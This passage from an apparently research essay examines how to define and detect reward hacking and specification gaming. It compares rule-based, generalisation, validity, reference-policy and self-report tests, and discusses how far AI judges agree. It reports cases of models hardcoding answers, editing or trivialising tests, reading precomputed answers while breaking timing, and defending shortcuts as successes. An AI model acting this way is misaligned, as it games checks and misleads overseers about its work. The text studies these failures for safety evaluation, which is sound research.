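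Another option is to accept several standards. Kauppinen does this for art, where a young woman may be excited by something an old man finds annoying, even if both are ideal critics. "Beautiful" then means beautiful to critics of a certain kind. But a developer who publishes how often a model games its tasks can't easily add that the figure holds only for designers of a certain kind, such as those who read the marketing tweets first.

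### Standing in for an idealized designer

Nobody can consult an idealized designer. At best, one can improve real designers a little by telling them more, giving them time or bringing in outsiders.

Disclosure helps most when the designers lack a fact they could easily grasp, like the raters who saw only one camera angle, and much less when they can't follow what the system is doing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a human overseer could not have predicted how good AlphaGo's Move 37 would be. When the reward may be faulty, a strategy people don't understand may be brilliant or may be exploiting a mistake, and they can't always tell which, or even notice that they are in this situation. So when designers may not understand a strategy, Farquhar and colleagues' definition depends on what the designers would want if they did understand it.

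Their solution is to train the system so that it has less reason to learn such strategies. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. It can therefore benefit from setting up an exploit now that pays off several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues replace the later rewards with an approval score A, which is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be, so that the agent maximises

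r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens after the action. An agent that sets up an exploit for later gains nothing from it unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained using the overseer's approval scored lower on the measured reward but much better on the held-back tests.

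The overseer can put a lot of effort into the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, tournaments and research projects, since some training can wait for the results. This is probably as close as anyone has come to Christiano's overseer who considers each action at length. But the approval still comes from real people, who may like a single flattering answer, and the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look good to them. They would also give little credit to a move like Move 37, so the system may fail to learn some excellent strategies along with the bad ones.

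Extra time helps when designers already have the facts but haven't worked out what they mean. Mario Krenn needed days of discussion to understand how a program had reached ten dimensions. Extra time is riskier when designers are still deciding what they want, since they may come to want whatever the system produces. A team can guard against this by writing down its first verdict and its reasons, then doing the same a week later. If the verdict has changed, the notes may show whether the team learned something about the behaviour or adopted a new standard.

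Outside reviewers can supply facts that the designers missed, as the person who tested Sakana's kernels did. They can also point out that a company stands to gain from its own verdict, or that what it now approves conflicts with what it wrote before training. But they may have interests of their own, and they have no special authority over what the task was for. If a shop owner has heard all their evidence and is still pleased with the high prices, the reviewers have learned what an informed designer wants. Anyone who still thinks the program gamed its task needs a reason that doesn't depend on the owner's approval.

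## Judging without the designers' approval

Someone who thinks the shop's pricing program gamed its task could look for a test that doesn't depend on the owner's approval. Researchers already use such tests, partly because they have thousands of runs to sort and can't ask a designer about each one. They check whether the system did something forbidden, whether its solution works on new inputs, whether its score still measures the intended skill, whether it did worse than ordinary behaviour, or whether it understood that it was cheating.

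### Forbidden acts

The simplest method is to list the acts that count as gaming and check whether the system did any of them. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, for example, Gomez (2026) counted a run as a hack if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed either of the two test files, even if its final program was correct.

Gomez tested whether agents would report faulty tests if they had a way to do so. Eight models worked on the nine ambiguous problems in Gabor and colleagues' collection, all of which have faulty tests. Some agents got an escalation channel (a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer), some got a written policy against reward hacking, and some got both. Agents hacked in 23.6 percent of runs with neither and in 5.3 percent of runs with both.

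Gomez had GPT-4o read the problem and the agent's final program, and used a script to check whether either test file had changed during the run. A run counted as a hack if either method flagged it. Gomez's figures imply that GPT-4o alone flagged 98 of the 193 hacks, the script alone flagged 93, and both flagged only 2. The two methods rarely flagged the same run because GPT-4o wasn't shown what the agent had done to the test files, and the script didn't examine the program.

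The rule works well for ten runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the tests and a wrong program passed. The changed file is enough to classify each run as specification gaming, even if a designer would be pleased with the score.

But in 70 of the 95 runs with a changed test file, the final program was correct. The original tests were faulty, so some of these agents may have been repairing them. The agents with neither the policy nor the channel also hadn't been told to leave the files alone. If we leave out the 70 runs, the hacking rate falls from 23.6 to 15.3 percent without the two measures and from 5.3 to 3.6 percent with both. The measures still seem to work, but about a third of the original hacks no longer count. The rule also misses any exploit that isn't on the list, such as the Lego arm flipping its brick.

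People still rely on somebody's purpose when they decide what goes on the list. Gabor and colleagues count most changes to the test files as reward hacking, but not deletion. Gemini deleted the testing script in six runs, apparently because it was trained to tidy up after itself, and its program was correct each time. The exception is sensible, but it depends on knowing what the script was for and that deleting it hadn't helped the program pass.

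The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also starts from rules, defining cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. But it adds that the action must be a shortcut that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit", and the rules alone are not enough to judge whether an action meets that condition.

### Failure to generalise

Gomez gave the agents a policy with an explicitly incomplete list of forbidden acts and a general definition of reward hacking. An approach is reward hacking if it "would not work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment".

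This handles hardcoding well. A program that prints stored answers fails on new inputs, whether or not the designers approve of it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains data-analysis tasks that make such failures easy to measure. In one task, an agent had to predict a number for each row of a table. Each row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number depended partly on the row's features and partly on an offset specific to that entity. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so the agent could average an entity's training numbers and reuse the result. This lookup was useless on a hidden test with new entities.

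Across three types of task and seven agents, AI judges counted 57.1 percent of runs as hacks. In the tasks that asked for a number, the typical error of runs judged to be hacks grew by 1.005 between the public and hidden tests, compared with 0.012 for other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

The rule also flags honest mistakes. Gabor and colleagues held back some of the tests for their 145 unambiguous problems. According to their figures, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two had hardcoded answers, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts. Each honest attempt failed just one hidden test, which can happen when a program misses an unusual case or runs too slowly.

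A more serious problem is that some exploits generalise perfectly. The Lego arm could flip its brick from any starting position and collect the grasping reward every time. Flipping would fail in an evaluation environment that measured another point on the brick, but actually stacking the bricks would fail in one that rewarded upside-down bricks, so somebody has to decide which environment is relevant.

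Whether a program is gaming can also depend on which new inputs its designers care about. Suppose a company wants to predict how much its existing customers will spend next month. Their past spending is an excellent guide, so a program that looks it up is a legitimate solution. The same program is useless for new customers, and would count as gaming if the company wanted to predict their spending.

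### Validity of measurement

One can ask whether a high score still measures what the evaluation was meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, take this approach in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between "what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the task works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement.

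A search for cheating in the records of CAISI's past evaluations found a case in a benchmark where models had to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. In at least 4.8 percent of the logs, the model succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead. This needn't break any stated rule, and the attack might work on many other servers. But it doesn't show that the model can exploit the vulnerability, so it correctly counts as cheating under the validity test, though it might not under the previous two.

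The classification can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR (2026) estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long people take to do it. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, METR's usual method, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The validity test doesn't help with systems that nobody is evaluating, such as the shop's pricing program, which sets prices and doesn't measure anything. The test may also cover too much. A model that remembers a benchmark's answers from its training data invalidates the measurement, even if it is only answering the questions as well as it can.

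This test depends on a purpose. NIST judges cheating by "the violation of the evaluator's intent", whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the task required. So the test replaces the designers' verdict with an earlier intention. If the evaluators wrote down the skill they meant to measure, an auditor can show that a score they were happy with doesn't measure it. But the auditor can't use this test to show that the skill wasn't worth measuring.

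CAISI uses language models to look for violations of that intent. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the models receive a list of known risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and can also flag an "unintended solution". Someone has to decide what was intended before writing those examples.

### Comparison with a reference policy

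The definition by Skalse and colleagues counts nearly every imperfect proxy as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a less strict definition. It adds a reference policy, written π₀ here, which represents some ordinary way of behaving.

Their definition has two conditions. The proxy reward R̃ must be correlated with the true reward R over the situations and actions that occur under π₀:

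r = E₀[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ̃ × (R − J(π₀, R)) / σ ] > 0.

E₀ is the average over what happens under π₀, J(π, R) is the average reward R that a policy π earns, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. This condition excludes proxies that were never reasonable. If a designer accidentally rewards the exact opposite of what they want, the result will be bad, but Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it reward hacking.

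A policy π that was optimised for the proxy is then hacking if

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R),

which means that it earns less true reward than ordinary behaviour does.

Suppose the simplified Lego arm's reference policy is clumsy stacking and each attempt is a single step. Each attempt either produces a stack or fails, and a stack earns more in both training reward and true reward, so r = 1. Clumsy stacking earns an average true reward of 0.1 and always flipping the brick earns 0, so the flip is hacking. Skilled stacking earns 0.9, so it isn't hacking. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one classifies each policy as hacking or not.

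Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated environments. In one, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to maximise average speed blocked highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 thousand under the reference policy to −57.38 thousand.

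The verdict can be wrong if the reference policy is too weak or too strong. If the reference is an arm that moves at random, with a true reward of about 0, flipping the brick wouldn't count as hacking because it does no worse. If the reference is skilled stacking, an arm that learned only clumsy stacking would count as hacking, because its true reward of 0.1 is below the reference's 0.9. But the clumsy arm is just bad at stacking and hasn't exploited anything.

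Someone therefore has to choose the reference policy as well as the true reward. In a talk about the paper, Laidlaw says that the reference policy may represent behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward function. The paper describes the true reward as underlying the designer's intent.

In an experiment with language models, nobody could write the true reward down, so the researchers used a large reward model in its place and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train on the large one because they found that it could be hacked too. To recognise that as a hack, they must have had some idea of what a good answer was apart from the large model's scores.

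### The system's own understanding

Language models can often describe what their users want, so one could count a behaviour as gaming if the model understood that it went against those wishes. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. The model wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and prevented the scoring system from timing the work properly. METR asked o3 10 times whether this matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

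This test matches the ordinary idea of cheating, which usually involves knowing that one is doing something wrong. But it excludes some of the best-known cases of specification gaming, such as the program that collected points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race. METR points out that the program couldn't have known it was reward hacking, since it had no information about how people intended the game to work. The same is true of the Lego arm.

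It is also unclear how to judge a model that acts on a false belief. In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored where it could access them and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking while admitting that it might not be cheating.

Models' answers about their own conduct aren't reliable. On some other tasks, o3 consistently told METR that its hacks were what the user wanted. In a 2026 AISI study, newer models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. Prasad and colleagues looked at what agents wrote in the 681 runs that both of their judges counted as hacks. The agents questioned whether their method was valid in 113 of these runs, but in 291 they identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

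Some of these models may have misunderstood the task, and others may have learned to defend a high score. Training can also change what they say, as it did when Jose and Stastny taught a model to speak well of hacking. If gaming depended on the model's opinion, such training would reduce gaming without changing the model's behaviour.

METR asked o3 about the user's intention, so the purpose in this test is the user's. o3's answer is a guess about what someone else wanted, much like an outsider's guess about the designers' verdict.

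Models can be more useful when they report faults in the task. Gomez found that 153 of the 154 reports sent through the escalation channel correctly identified the fault in the tests, so whoever wrote those tests could have learned from the reports.

### The five tests compared

The answers in the table assume that somebody has already supplied what each test needs, such as the list of forbidden acts or the true reward.

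| Test | Is it circular? | Can it expose a designer's error? | Can it be applied today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | No, if the list describes acts such as changing a file | Yes, if the designer missed a forbidden act, but not if the list is bad | Yes, for acts that leave a trace |
| Failure to generalise | No, once someone has chosen the new inputs | Yes, if the designer wrongly thought the solution was general | Yes, where there are new inputs with known answers |
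| Validity of measurement | No, if the evaluators described the skill without mentioning cheating | Yes, if the score doesn't measure that skill, but not if they chose the wrong skill | Yes, for evaluations, though someone has to review the records |
| Reference policy | No, because the verdict follows from the numbers | Yes, if the designer misjudged the results, but not if the true reward is wrong | Mostly in simulations, where researchers can calculate the true reward |
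| System's understanding | No, if the question is about the user's wishes and not about gaming | Sometimes, if the system reports a fault in the task | Only for systems that can answer, and their answers are unreliable |

All five can avoid circularity and show that designers got some facts wrong. None can show by itself that the designers wanted the wrong thing, because each takes its standard from the designers or from someone else who may also be mistaken. For example, the shop's program passes the reference-policy test if the true reward is profit, but fails if the true reward includes the customers' losses.

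### What agreement between judges shows

Researchers often have language models apply these tests, then check how reliable the verdicts are by comparing those of two models. Prasad and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 1,177 of the 1,258 BaitBench runs they judged, or 93.6 percent.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

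κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which the judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but at its usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two judges would have agreed on about half of the runs by chance, so κ = (0.936 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.872, which is high.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In one type of BaitBench task, the correct labels were random, so no honest method could reliably beat a coin toss. The judges agreed on 86.4 percent of these runs, but because both usually found no hacking, they would have agreed on over 70 percent by chance, and kappa was only 0.52.

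A high kappa shows that two judges applied a rule the same way, but not that the rule was right. Both BaitBench judges used the same instructions to decide whether the submitted program failed to track "the intended objective". Under those instructions, misusing the test data during the work didn't count as reward hacking if the final program didn't reflect it.

This mattered in the task with random labels. Agents often used the test's labels to compare possible programs, although their instructions forbade it. The judges counted only 16.3 percent of these runs as hacks. With a rule based on forbidden acts, they could have flagged many more and agreed with each other just as often, so we can't use their agreement to decide which rule is better.

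Agreement isn't even strong evidence that the judges applied their own rule correctly, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues had people label 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. The two AI judges gave the same clear verdict on 23 of the runs that people could also decide, but the human label matched that verdict in only 18. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average.

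Disagreement can be more informative. Gomez had Claude Fable 5 write programs to check whether answers to the nine faulty problems were correct, and had GLM-5.2 write its own versions from the problem statements alone. On 424 disputed runs, the verdicts from GLM's programs differed from the study's recorded results in 24 cases. Ten arose because Gomez had corrected one of the checking programs but hadn't updated the results, an easy fix. In the other 14, the answer was correct, but GPT-4o had flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious. More checking wouldn't resolve those cases, because someone first has to decide whether a correct answer is enough or the agent must also have reached it properly.
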